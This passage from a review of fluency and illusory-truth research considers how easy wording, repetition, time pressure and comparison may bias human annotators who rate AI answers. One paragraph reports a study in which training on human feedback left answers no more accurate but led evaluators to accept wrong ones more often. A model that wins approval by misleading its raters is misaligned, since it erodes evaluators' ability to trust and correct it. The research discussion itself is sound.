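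Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, tested this by having people judge a clear or faint statement after a series of statements that either matched it in clarity or noticeably differed. People believed clear statements more than faint ones only when the clarity had just changed. The effect size d was 0.51, compared with 0.13 in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. Laham, Alter and Goodwin found the same pattern in moral judgments. People judged acts such as a family eating its dead dog less harshly when the description was in clear type, but only if the preceding descriptions had been faint.

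Aktepe and Heck (2025) failed to replicate the finding on truth in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, which reports two online studies, one of them preregistered. They also varied how many faint or clear statements appeared in a row. People read the clear statements faster, but neither clarity nor a sudden change in clarity affected belief. When Aktepe and Heck combined their data with earlier studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

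Relative ease has stronger support from experiments on repetition. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) gave some participants the usual mix of repeated and new items to judge, and others only repeated items. Repetition strongly increased both belief and liking in the mixed lists, but both effects disappeared when every item was repeated.

A simple calculation shows why relative ease would produce this result. Suppose people compare the ease of each statement, $f_i$, with the average ease of the list, $\bar f$:

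$$r_i = f_i - \bar f.$$

If repetition adds one unit of ease and half the statements in a list are repeats, the average gain is 0.5 units. Each repeated statement is then 0.5 units easier than average, and each new one is 0.5 units harder. If all the statements are repeats, the average gain is 1 unit and no statement differs from it. New statements in a mixed list may therefore lose credibility merely because the others are easier. This could help explain why the truth effect is larger when measured between items than within items.

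Photographs can have a similar effect on belief. People more often accept the claim "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" when it appears with a picture of macadamia nuts, though the picture is no evidence for it. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues found this effect when the same people judged claims with and without photographs, but not when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them.

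Averages across studies could therefore depend on how many of them used mixed lists. A reviewer of an early draft of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues made this point and asked for a separate analysis of each design.

The two ear answers are like a mixed list of two, so relative ease should favour the familiar one. If both used stock phrasing, they would be more like a list of repeats, and the phrasing should give neither an advantage. An annotator who scores answers one at a time still compares each one with whatever she has just read, so she might give the familiar answer a higher score after ten awkward responses than after ten smooth ones.

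### More exposure than what?

The mere exposure effect may depend on comparison in the same way. When researchers show some characters nine times and others once, the two groups differ in both absolute and relative exposure. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, tried to separate these two kinds of exposure.

In older experiments with Chinese characters, people gave characters they had seen nine times lower average ratings when the other characters had appeared more often. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was 0.77 when the others had appeared three times, 0.20 when they had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they had appeared 243 times. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

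In their third experiment, 400 American adults watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. One group saw some items in each slideshow nine times, some three times and some once. Three other groups saw slideshows of only two items, which appeared equally often. The table gives average liking on the same scale.

| Times an item appeared | Items with different frequencies | Items with equal frequency |
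|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Liking rose by 0.52 points between one exposure and nine when items competed, and by 0.22 when they didn't. Both increases were statistically significant, so absolute exposure still mattered. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the items that appeared once, which people liked much less when other items appeared more often. Part of this gap could come from the length of the slideshows, since the competing items were also shown among more items. If the same pattern holds for wording, putting the two ear answers together may lower people's liking for the unusual one more than it raises their liking for the familiar one.

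The fourth experiment separated relative and absolute exposure more directly. Each of 192 adults saw six items per slideshow. Half the participants saw items one, three or nine times, so nine was the highest frequency. The other half saw items 9, 18 or 27 times, so nine was the lowest. The researchers also told some participants that the foreign words had positive meanings and others that the meanings were negative, and added matching English words such as "sunrise" or "bankrupt".

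Average liking rose with relative exposure, from 0.05 for the items with the least to 0.19 for those in the middle and 0.22 for those with the most. After Mrkva and Van Boven accounted for relative exposure, the absolute number of exposures had no detectable effect. The increase in liking came entirely from the positive words, whose ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.96, while ratings of the negative words hardly changed. The standard deviation for positive words was about 1.45, so their increase was a d of only 0.2.

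The failure to find an effect of absolute exposure is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. In both groups, the items with the highest relative position had also appeared the most times, so the two effects can only be separated by comparing different people. Those people may use the rating scale differently, and that variation could easily hide a small effect of absolute exposure. The third experiment, with 400 people, did find such an effect.

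### Standing out

Mrkva and Van Boven propose that people like repeated items partly because those items are salient, meaning they stand out from their surroundings. Salience depends on context, so a dull blue dress is salient on a rack of bright red ones but not on a rack of other blue dresses.

Salience and ease can go together, as when a friend in a red shirt is easy to spot among strangers. They can also conflict, since a misspelled word stands out on a page but is harder to read than the words around it. In the experiments, people's ratings of how much an item stood out were only weakly related to their ratings of how easy it was to process.

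The two explanations also make different predictions. If repetition works because easy processing feels pleasant, it should only make evaluations more positive. Mrkva and Van Boven expect salience to make people like things more, but also to make their opinions more extreme and their emotional reactions stronger. For something pleasant, greater liking and more extreme opinions both raise the rating. For something unpleasant, greater liking raises the rating but more extreme opinions lower it, which would explain why exposure didn't improve ratings of the negative words.

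The fifth experiment varied salience and ease while showing every item equally often. On each screen, 180 adults saw nine Chinese characters or Turkish words, one of which was a different shade of grey. Dark grey is easy to read on white and hard to read on black, so changing the background could make the odd one out either the only easy item or the only hard one.

| Average liking, from −3 to 3 | Easy to read | Hard to read |
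|---|---|---|
| Item stood out | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Item blended in | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Ease and salience increased liking by similar amounts, so people liked a hard item that stood out about as much as an easy item that blended in.

The researchers also estimated that, in the first experiment, salience could explain about three times as much of the effect of repetition as ease could. But people rated salience, ease and liking one after another on similar scales, and liking an item may lead someone to say that it stands out. Mrkva and Van Boven accept that both properties may contribute. They also point out that people judge ease by comparison, so the results on relative exposure don't rule out fluency.

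For the ear answers, ease and salience may push an annotator towards different choices. The familiar answer is easier to process, but "thins its air" may stand out if she has read hundreds of conventional explanations. Mrkva and Van Boven note that a new item among many familiar ones attracts attention because it differs from all of them. Salience should strengthen her approval if she thinks the phrase is inventive and her disapproval if she thinks it is clumsy. The added disapproval may outweigh any general liking for things that stand out. Annotators who disagree about the phrase would then disagree more strongly than they would about a plainer one.

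### Can ease matter without a comparison?

Winkielman and colleagues argue that ease can feel good even when it is expected. Two push-ups feel easy and twenty feel hard, whatever a person expected. People also enjoy familiar food that tastes just as they expected. On this view, the familiar ear answer would be slightly pleasant to read even if the annotator had never seen an awkward one.

People don't always welcome surprising ease. A book or puzzle may disappoint them if it turns out to be too easy. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people may be upset to find they have misjudged their own abilities. An annotator who expects an explanation of air pressure to be demanding could find the familiar answer too simple, though this seems unlikely for a question about popping ears.

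Experiments can test for effects without direct comparison by showing each person only one version of a text. Oppenheimer's students each read a single essay or abstract, and most of his results favoured the easier version. In Mrkva and Van Boven's third experiment, exposure increased liking a little under half as much when there was no competing frequency as when there was one. Both results suggest that some effect remains when people rate items separately.

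Wänke and Hansen reply to evidence like Oppenheimer's that someone who opens a text in a difficult font finds it not only hard to read but harder than texts usually are. She compares it with her ordinary reading even if the experimenter gives her nothing to compare it with. This is plausible, but it makes the strong version of their theory difficult to test, because every adult reader has expectations about how easy a text will be. Wänke and Hansen don't defend that version, and accept that people may use both the level of ease and changes in it. They claim that researchers have less evidence for the effect of the level than they assume, because most experiments changed both at once.

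### What else becomes easier to judge

Comparison can also make *substance* easier to judge. Decision researchers distinguish joint evaluation, in which a person sees the options together, from separate evaluation, in which she sees only one. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

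Hsee proposed that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A second dictionary lets people compare the number of entries, so they give that number more weight.

Side-by-side comparison can make ease more or less important to an annotator, depending on which attribute is harder to judge when she sees only one answer. Wänke and Hansen's theory suggests that ease is harder. Eleven seconds of slightly slow reading means little without a standard, and the familiar answer provides one. Comparison should therefore increase the weight of ease.

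But awkward wording could also be like the torn cover, a flaw that a reader notices immediately, and completeness like the number of entries. An annotator who reads one answer may not realise that it omits something useful until she sees another that includes it. In that case, comparison should lead her to give more weight to substance.

These predictions can be written as a sum. Let $\Delta e$ be the familiar answer's advantage in ease and $\Delta s$ its advantage in substance, with weights $w_e$ and $w_s$. The chance that it comes out ahead is

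$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_e\Delta e + w_s\Delta s)}}.$$

Suppose the familiar answer is one unit easier to process. In the original pair, the two answers have equal substance, so $\Delta s = 0$. In a second version, the unusual answer also tells the traveller to swallow during the descent, so $\Delta s = -1$. The weights below are invented. Both are 0.2 when the answers are rated separately, and comparing the answers raises one of them to 0.6.

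| Effect of comparison | Familiar answer ahead, same substance | Familiar answer ahead, unusual answer has extra advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate ratings) | 55% | 50% |
| Ease counts for more | 65% | 60% |
| Substance counts for more | 55% | 40% |

Both answers in the original pair give the same three steps, so attention to substance doesn't help the unusual one and may even leave ease of reading as the only basis for choosing. An annotator who can choose a tie might do so, but one who has to pick a winner could choose the answer that was easier to read. The second pair is a better test because the predictions fall on opposite sides of the 50% baseline.

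Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same model responses and found that the two implied different preferences about 60% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable, because two responses can receive the same rating. But they also describe a case in which people rated a denser response higher and then favoured accuracy when they compared the pair. This fits the prediction that comparison draws attention to substance. It is weaker evidence about ease, since dense text is often harder to read and people may prefer it because it contains more information.

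The HelpSteer2 data include both ratings and side-by-side choices, so they would allow a more direct test. For pairs of answers with similar accuracy, researchers could check whether a base model's log-likelihood predicts the choices better than the differences in ratings. They would need to know how annotators produced the ratings, because someone who scores two answers to the same prompt in a row is already comparing them. The result would also help researchers interpret typicality bias, since a well-known estimate of it comes from ratings, while most developers train on choices.

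## Time pressure, mental load and deliberation

An annotator with a minute for each comparison can't check every claim, so one might expect her to rely more on how easily an answer reads. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, argue that most explanations of the illusory truth effect lead to this expectation. Ease is available at once and takes no effort, whereas careful analysis requires time, attention and motivation, so ease should matter more to people who are hurried or distracted than to people who think carefully.

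### Deadlines

Psychologists at the University of Mannheim tested the effect of time pressure in three experiments. In the first, 70 students read 80 trivia statements, such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal", and guessed whether a man or a woman had come up with each one. Five minutes later they judged 40 of these statements and 40 new ones as true or false. Each statement was on the screen for three seconds before the answer options appeared. Half the students then had 650 milliseconds to respond. The others had no time limit and were told to think carefully.

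Students facing the deadline took about a third of a second to respond, compared with 2.3 seconds for unhurried students. But the deadline didn't increase the effect of repetition. Hurried students called 62% of the repeated statements true, compared with 61% for unhurried students. Across both groups, students called 51% of the new statements true.

The second experiment, with 149 students, used recordings so that nobody could gain time by reading faster. It also included statements that most people could judge from what they knew. The third, with 98 students, reworded the statements when repeating them and based each hurried student's deadline on how fast that student had answered earlier. Repetition increased belief in both experiments, and the deadline didn't significantly change the effect in either.

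Across the three experiments, the effect size for repetition was 0.45 with a deadline and 0.54 without one. The pooled data were about 16 times as likely if deadlines had no effect as if they made repetition more persuasive. Hurried students were no worse at telling true statements from false ones, which suggests that people retrieve familiar facts quickly and without much effort.

Deadlines may also have left the students with less processing fluency to rely on. In the first experiment, unhurried students responded about 590 milliseconds faster to repeated statements than to new ones. For hurried students, the difference was only 45 milliseconds.

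These deadlines applied to the last second of a judgment, after people had taken in the statement. An annotator with a minute per pair isn't hurried by that standard, but she may still lack the time to read the second answer carefully or look up a claim. The Mannheim results make it less likely that hurry itself increases her reliance on familiarity, but they don't show what happens when she doesn't have time to check.

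### Keeping something else in mind

Garcia-Marques and her co-authors varied attention and motivation. In their first experiment, 113 students listened to 26 statements and rated how interesting they were. They then judged the truth of 20 statements, half of them repeated. The researchers told some students to give their first intuitive judgment and others to be careful and accurate. Half of each group also had to remember a string of eight characters throughout the task, while the other half wrote it down before starting.

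| Instruction | Remembering the string? | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | Yes | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| Intuitive | No | 85% | 46% | 39 points |
| Careful | Yes | 81% | 41% | 40 points |
| Careful | No | 71% | 46% | 25 points |

The effect of repetition was about a third smaller among students who judged carefully with nothing else to remember, but it was still large. The other three groups didn't differ reliably, so trying to be careful had no clear benefit for students who were distracted. The evidence for the reduction is modest, since the groups averaged fewer than 30 students. Nadarevic and Rinnewitz had given people similar instructions in an unpublished 2011 study and found that careful judgment made no difference.

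The second experiment showed 62 students new statements in clear or faint colours. Students who judged intuitively believed the clear statements slightly more (4.21 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale), while those who judged carefully believed the faint ones slightly more (4.33 to 4.23). This reversal was evident only among students who had nothing to remember. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that these students noticed the colours, recognised them as a possible source of bias and overcorrected. They may have accepted familiarity with a statement's meaning as a better reason for belief. Each group had only about 15 students, so the reversal needs replication, especially since Aktepe and Heck found no effect of colour contrast on belief.

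Distraction can also make repetition less persuasive. *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (2024) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, with 132 adults in the analysis, some people read trivia claims without interruption. Others had to say whether an underlined word in each claim had fewer than three vowels, or whether it named something bigger than a shoebox, both when they read the claims and when they later judged them. The researchers had predicted that distraction would increase the effect of repetition by drawing attention away from truth, but across the three experiments combined, the effect was larger without the extra task.

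One explanation is that people who are counting vowels think less about what a claim means, so it is less familiar when they meet it again. Distraction could therefore have two opposing effects, since it may leave people less able to question a claim but also with a weaker memory of it. Which effect matters more could depend on the task. In 1992, Begg, Anas and Farinacci found that dividing people's attention during the first reading *increased* the effect of repetition.

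People who did better on the extra task also showed a larger effect of repetition, perhaps because they could do both tasks at once and still take in the claims. But the correlation could also reflect effort, since participants who weren't paying attention would do badly on the extra task and show little effect of repetition or anything else.

Annotators face similar extra tasks. If an annotator's guidelines list ten criteria, she has to keep them in mind while she reads, which could limit how much an instruction to "judge accuracy carefully" helps her. If she is only checking whether the bullet points are formatted correctly, she may absorb so little of the content that it hardly affects her later beliefs.

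### Quick pleasure and slower interest

Thinking time could affect liking differently from belief. In 2015, Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr proposed a two-stage account of how people come to like things for their appearance or style. The first reaction is automatic, and ease is pleasant while difficulty is unpleasant. People with the time and the wish to understand more go on to a deliberate stage, where difficulty can become an advantage. If their effort makes a difficult object easier to grasp, they find it interesting. If the difficulty remains, they are confused, and if there was nothing to work out, they are bored.

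On this account, an annotator who only glances at "a climbing cabin thins its air" would dislike it slightly. With more time, she might work out that it is a compact description of falling pressure and enjoy having done so. She would find the familiar answer pleasant at first, but would find nothing more to discover in it.

The account helps explain why some researchers find that people prefer easy things and others find that they prefer challenging ones. The evidence for it comes mainly from studies of visual objects. In a 2017 experiment with abstract art, Graf and Landwehr found that easy pictures gave pleasure through an immediate feeling, while difficult pictures became interesting when effort made them easier. But people expect abstract art to take some effort, and they don't usually look at it to answer a question. A traveller who wants to know why their ears are sore might find an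 unusual explanation interesting and still prefer the plain one.

Szpunar and colleagues' music experiments are consistent with the second stage, because close attention eventually made repeated music less appealing, but boredom would also explain that result. The Mannheim experiments can't support the first stage because they measured belief, not liking.

To test this with text, researchers could give people either a few seconds or a full minute with the two ear answers, then ask them to rate separately how pleasant, interesting and good each one was. If the account applies to annotation, extra time should help the unusual answer, but only among people who come to understand "thins its air". Ratings of interest should also rise before the overall choice changes, because an annotator may find a phrase interesting and still decide that it doesn't belong in a medical explanation.

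### Checking truth the first time

Judging a statement's truth on first reading can completely prevent repetition from making it seem truer, at least for a short time. In *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2014), people who judged the same statements twice, ten minutes apart, didn't believe them more the second time. Brashier and others reported in 2020 that an early focus on accuracy prevented the effect.

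Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested the illusory-truth effect with claims about invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 adults read 60 claims. Some were labeled as advertising, some as findings from scientific studies, and the rest had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, the participants rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They believed the repeated claims more, and the labels made no significant difference.

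In the second experiment, 519 other adults rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and they later believed repeated and new claims about equally. Because the two instructions were in separate experiments, people were not randomly assigned to them. But both samples were large and came from the same online panel, and the procedures were otherwise identical.

The early rating could have helped in at least two ways. People may have stored a verdict with each claim, such as "probably false", and remembered some of those verdicts later. Or they may have noticed that many of the claims were doubtful and stopped treating familiarity as a sign of truth.

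Bell and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these explanations. Some participants saw mostly advertising (60% of the claims), and others saw mostly scientific findings. Seeing mostly advertising did not make people more suspicious of repeated claims, although it should have if they had learned how far to trust familiarity. Claims labelled as advertising got lower ratings in the final test, as they had in the first ratings. This fits the idea that people sometimes remembered their verdicts, although the difference was small.

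Such memories don't last. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the effect of repetition returned when the second judgment came a week later. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) found a similar result in *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability*, where 116 students rated the truth of statements in three weekly sessions. Average ratings on a six-point scale rose from 3.69 to 3.79 between the first and second sessions and, for another set of statements, from 3.60 to 3.79 between the second and third.

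Warnings reduce the effect without removing it. Nadarevic and Aßfalg showed this in 2017 by telling people about the effect and asking them to avoid it. In 2020, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz found that the effect was much smaller when people expected many of the statements to be false. Without a warning, the effect size was 1.42, compared with an average of about 0.5 in the 2010 meta-analysis. Many experimenters tell participants at the start that some statements are false, so their results may understate how much repetition affects people who have no reason to be suspicious.

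The timing of an instruction to be accurate matters because it determines what people can still change. An annotator reading a claim for the first time can look for a reason to doubt it and remember what she decided. When she sees the claim again, it already feels familiar, and she may not know why. Judging carefully at that point can still help if she knows the relevant facts or can look them up. In the third Mannheim experiment, however, everyone read a short speech about the importance of accuracy just before the final judgments, and repetition still raised the share of statements they called true from 48% to 59%.

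A developer could have annotators mark doubtful claims in each answer before they choose between the two. This should protect somewhat against a specialist error that a model keeps repeating, because annotators would first see the error at work. It would protect much less against the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, which most annotators first heard years ago. Annotators would also need to see the verdict on a claim again after a week or so, when they may have forgotten it.

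None of these experiments varied how well a claim was worded. If the annotator finds the familiar ear answer more believable because of its smooth phrasing, an earlier accuracy check might help by giving her facts to rely on, even though the phrasing would be just as smooth.

### Are some people more susceptible?

If repetition sways some people much more than others, a developer might test applicants and hire the least susceptible. This would work only if a person's result today predicted their result next month.

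Calio and colleagues tested 166 adults in two sessions about a week apart. In each session, they sorted 20 statements by topic and later rated the truth of those and 20 new ones. A person's score was the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Repetition increased belief in both sessions, and about 64% of people had a positive score each time. But a person's two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Among the 116 students who rated the same statements twice, the correlation was 0.12.

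This could mean that susceptibility changes from week to week, or that the test is too noisy to measure it. To find out, Calio and colleagues split each person's ratings from a single session into random halves and scored each half. The correlations between the halves ranged from −0.15 to 0.11, so the test is too unreliable to show whether a person's susceptibility changes over a week.

De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in their preprint *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, where people differed consistently in how much repetition affected them. Their two experiments, with 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the UK, collected 200 judgments from each person across five sessions over 33 days, for a total of 108,600.

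Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. If one test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long should have reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

Suppose 40 judgments give a reliability of 0.10, a generous assumption given Calio and colleagues' results. Then 200 judgments would give 0.36, which is still too low for decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for such decisions, would take 1,440 judgments.

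The preprint also used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from random variation in their answers, and it left only a short interval between reading and judging. Such a model can show that people differ without measuring any one person precisely. Schnuerch and colleagues used this kind of model when they found a minority who consistently believed repeated statements less. Both findings can therefore be right. Lasting differences may well exist, but an ordinary test is too short to identify who has them.

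Personality tests are unlikely to identify applicants who are less susceptible to repetition. In experiments published in 2020, De keersmaecker and others found no consistent relationship between the effect of repetition and cognitive ability, intuitive thinking or a preference for firm answers. Asking applicants how susceptible they are wouldn't help either. In an experiment reported in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, people thought repetition affected others more than themselves, and their predictions weren't significantly related to their actual results.

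A developer who rejected the half of applicants with the highest scores on a 20-minute test would therefore be choosing almost at random. Records of actual work are better because they can contain thousands of choices by the same person. A developer could use them to estimate how strongly each annotator favours predictable wording when the answers are equally accurate. But at 100 comparisons a week, 1,440 comparisons would take more than three months, and most real pairs differ in too many other ways to be useful. Testing what applicants know about the subjects they will judge would be easier, since repetition has less effect on statements people can check from memory.

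### Time, pay and checking at work

Annotation conditions vary greatly. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote without pay and take as long as they like. Contractors have guidelines, supervisors and often a quota. For HelpSteer3, a preference dataset released in 2025, Nvidia used specialists for subjects such as science and programming, and a specialist may judge an answer better in five minutes than a generalist would in twenty.

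Pay affects how long annotators spend on each comparison and what they try to achieve. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison loses money whenever she stops to look something up, whereas one on an hourly wage doesn't. Bonuses for accuracy might encourage annotators to check claims, but they probably wouldn't stop familiar claims from seeming true. Speckmann and Unkelbach found in 2021 that repetition still increased belief when people had a financial incentive to judge correctly.

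Having to write a justification, as HelpSteer2 annotators did, slows people down and makes them look for reasons. This is useful if an annotator finds she can't name anything wrong with an unusual answer. But "clearer" is an easy reason to write, and she may use it to defend a choice she had already made. Having to quote the sentence that contains an error makes it harder for her to rely on a general impression.

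The best-known experiment on evaluators with limited time, now mostly of historical interest, is from 2024, when Wen and others gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained on human feedback, its answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The experiment compared models before and after training, and everyone had limited time, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers people would have caught with an extra hour, or whether easy wording led them to accept any.

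To measure the effect of time, a developer could randomly give annotators one, five or twenty minutes to judge the same pairs of answers. In some pairs, both answers would be correct and differ only in wording. In others, the smoother answer would contain a factual error. Half the annotators could also use a search engine. If extra time reduced mistakes only for those who could search, short deadlines would be causing mistakes by leaving too little time to check facts. If extra time also weakened the preference for the smoother of two correct answers, deliberation itself would be having an effect.

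## Which fluency and disfluency findings have replicated

A developer who can't give annotators more time might try to make them read more carefully, for example by showing the answers in a slightly hard-to-read font. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) describes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended this for people who check AI transcriptions. Collins traces the advice to a 2007 experiment that later researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce. Several other well-known claims about ease and difficulty have also done badly in replications, which raises the question of how far to trust the general theory.

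### Hard fonts and reasoning

In a 2007 experiment, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat costs a dollar more and the two together cost $1.10. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Half the students read the problems in ordinary black type and half in small, pale grey italics. Those who read the ordinary type solved an average of 1.90 problems, and those who read the grey type solved 2.45 (d = 0.71). Alter and colleagues proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and therefore thought harder.

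Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined data from an experiment on hard-to-read fonts and 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 participants. They solved an average of 1.43 problems in normal fonts and 1.42 in hard-to-read ones (d = −0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read fonts ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

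The original result came entirely from one problem, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the grey type solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with ordinary type. But in another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the 20 with ordinary type had probably done unusually badly by chance. If half of those 20 had solved it, the p-value would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03.

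A weak manipulation can't easily explain the failed replications. In the largest, with 5,191 people online, participants rated the hard font 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty and the normal one 1.8. Across four experiments that recorded time, people with the hard font took about 53 seconds instead of 50, though they may have spent the extra time reading or wondering about the font. One experimenter also measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people think hard, and found no difference between the fonts.

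Findings on other reasoning tasks have replicated little better. Alter and colleagues had also reported that a hard font improved performance on syllogisms, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Meyer and colleagues list one successful replication and four failures. According to Collins, Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated many psychology experiments, also found no effect. Meyer and Frederick did replicate an effect of fonts on bets about football games, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

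The experiments give a developer no reason to expect that a hard-to-read font would help an annotator check prose for errors, and it would slow the annotator's reading a little. The experiments used puzzles rather than prose checking, though, so the font might still help in some way that nobody has measured.

### Hard fonts and learning

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported in 2011 that hard-to-read fonts help people remember what they read. In one experiment, 27 people remembered more classroom-like material when it was in a hard-to-read font. In another, with 222 high school students, those whose course materials were in hard-to-read fonts scored higher on their assessments.

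Psychologists already knew that some difficulties help learning. For example, people remember a word better if they have to fill in its missing letters. Hard-to-read fonts might work the same way, by making people process the text more deeply. Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite, because a reader who has to decipher letters has less attention left for the meaning.

Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, combined the results of 25 articles on learning from written or spoken texts. The table gives the average effect of making a text harder to read or hear.

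| Outcome | Effect size d | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the text | −0.01 | 3,135 |
| Applying the material to new problems | 0.03 | 939 |
| People's own predictions of how much they would recall | −0.43 | 901 |
| Study time, when people set their own pace | 0.52 | 689 |

On average, people remembered about as much from the hard texts as from the easy ones, contrary to both theories' predictions. Those with the hard texts studied for longer and expected to remember less. The difference in expectations had a d of 0.43, which means that a random person with an easy text would expect to remember more than a random person with a hard one about 62% of the time.

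The estimate for recall is less reliable than it appears. Researchers whose own experiments were in the meta-analysis later checked it. They found two results that Xie and colleagues had entered in the wrong direction, and they couldn't reproduce several other values. The errors they describe didn't all shift the estimate in the same direction, so the true average may still be near zero. They were more successful in reproducing the result for new problems.

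The results also varied between experiments more than chance would explain, so hard fonts may help in some situations and hurt in others. In one of the misreported experiments, from 2017, a hard font made no difference immediately but improved memory two weeks later. This is an exception, and one experiment isn't enough to establish a delayed benefit.

Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015) suggested another reason for the original result. The fonts in the 2011 experiments were hard to read, but they were also unusual, and people may have paid more attention to them for that reason. Rummer and colleagues ran three slightly modified versions of the first experiment, and none reproduced the benefit.

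Earlier researchers may have used the wrong fonts. In 2018 a team of psychologists, marketing researchers and designers released Sans Forgetica, a back-slanted font with gaps in its letters, which they claimed had the right amount of difficulty. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues describe the team's unpublished evidence in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*. In a laboratory experiment with 96 students, people remembered 69% of word pairs in the chosen font and 61% in two other hard fonts, but they remembered almost as many (68%) in an ordinary font as in the chosen one. In a second experiment, with 303 students, people remembered 57% of information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50% from passages in Arial.

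Taylor and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, readers rated Sans Forgetica as harder to read than Arial (3.04 versus 2.32 on a seven-point scale). In the second, 156 people saw word pairs for a tenth of a second each and later recalled 40% of those in Sans Forgetica and 51% of those in Arial. Such a brief display may have made Sans Forgetica partly illegible, so in the next experiment 300 people read passages at their own pace. Across the three memory experiments, people never remembered text in Sans Forgetica better than text in Arial, and sometimes remembered it worse.

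In the first of three preregistered experiments in *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning*, Geller, Davis and Peterson found that people remembered words better when they had to supply missing letters, as in "G_RL", but not when the words were in Sans Forgetica. The missing-letter result shows that the experiment could detect a useful difficulty, which makes the lack of benefit from the font more convincing.

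### Easy names

Studies of names test whether ease of processing changes people's judgments, which is closer to what matters for an annotator. Alter and Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that shares in companies with easily pronounced names did better shortly after going on sale. In one of their analyses, $1,000 invested in a group of shares with easy names earned $112 more on the first day than the same amount invested in a group with difficult names.

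Company names are not assigned at random, so companies with easy names may also be better known or work in different industries. To address this, Alter and Oppenheimer compared ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares, and again found an advantage for pronounceable ones. In 2013 Green and Jame found that companies with short, easy names had more shareholders, more trading and higher valuations. This supports a link between names and investors' interest, but not the claim about first-day profits. The link is also still a correlation, although Green and Jame found similar changes after companies switched to easier names.

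Song and Schwarz (2009) asked students how harmful food additives seemed. They invented the additives' names, so they could make each one twelve letters long. The Association for Psychological Science's *If It’s Hard to Say, It Must be Risky* lists Magnalroxate as one of the easiest to pronounce and Hnegripitrom as one of the hardest. Students rated the additives with difficult names as more harmful and found those names more novel, which fits the idea that difficulty feels unfamiliar and that unfamiliar things seem risky.

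Bahník and Vranka (2015) made up new names and found that the hard-to-pronounce ones did not seem riskier. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, published in *Psychological Science*, concludes that the effect doesn't generalise beyond the original stimuli. "Hnegripitrom" may sound harmful for reasons that have nothing to do with pronunciation, such as a resemblance to an unpleasant word.

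Adding more participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose names differ in how harmful they sound, apart from any effect of pronunciation, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. If an experiment uses $k$ easy names and $k$ hard ones, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

from the choice of names alone. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and five names of each kind, this is about 0.32 points, even if a million people rate them. With 50 of each, it falls to 0.1. Bahník and Vranka therefore recommend treating the names as a random sample, just as researchers treat the participants.

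The same problem affects experiments on wording. Researchers who compared only the two ear answers couldn't tell whether annotators disliked unpredictable wording in general or just "thins its air". The earlier suggestion that "the Valsalva manoeuvre" might sound dangerous because the name is hard also looks weaker now.

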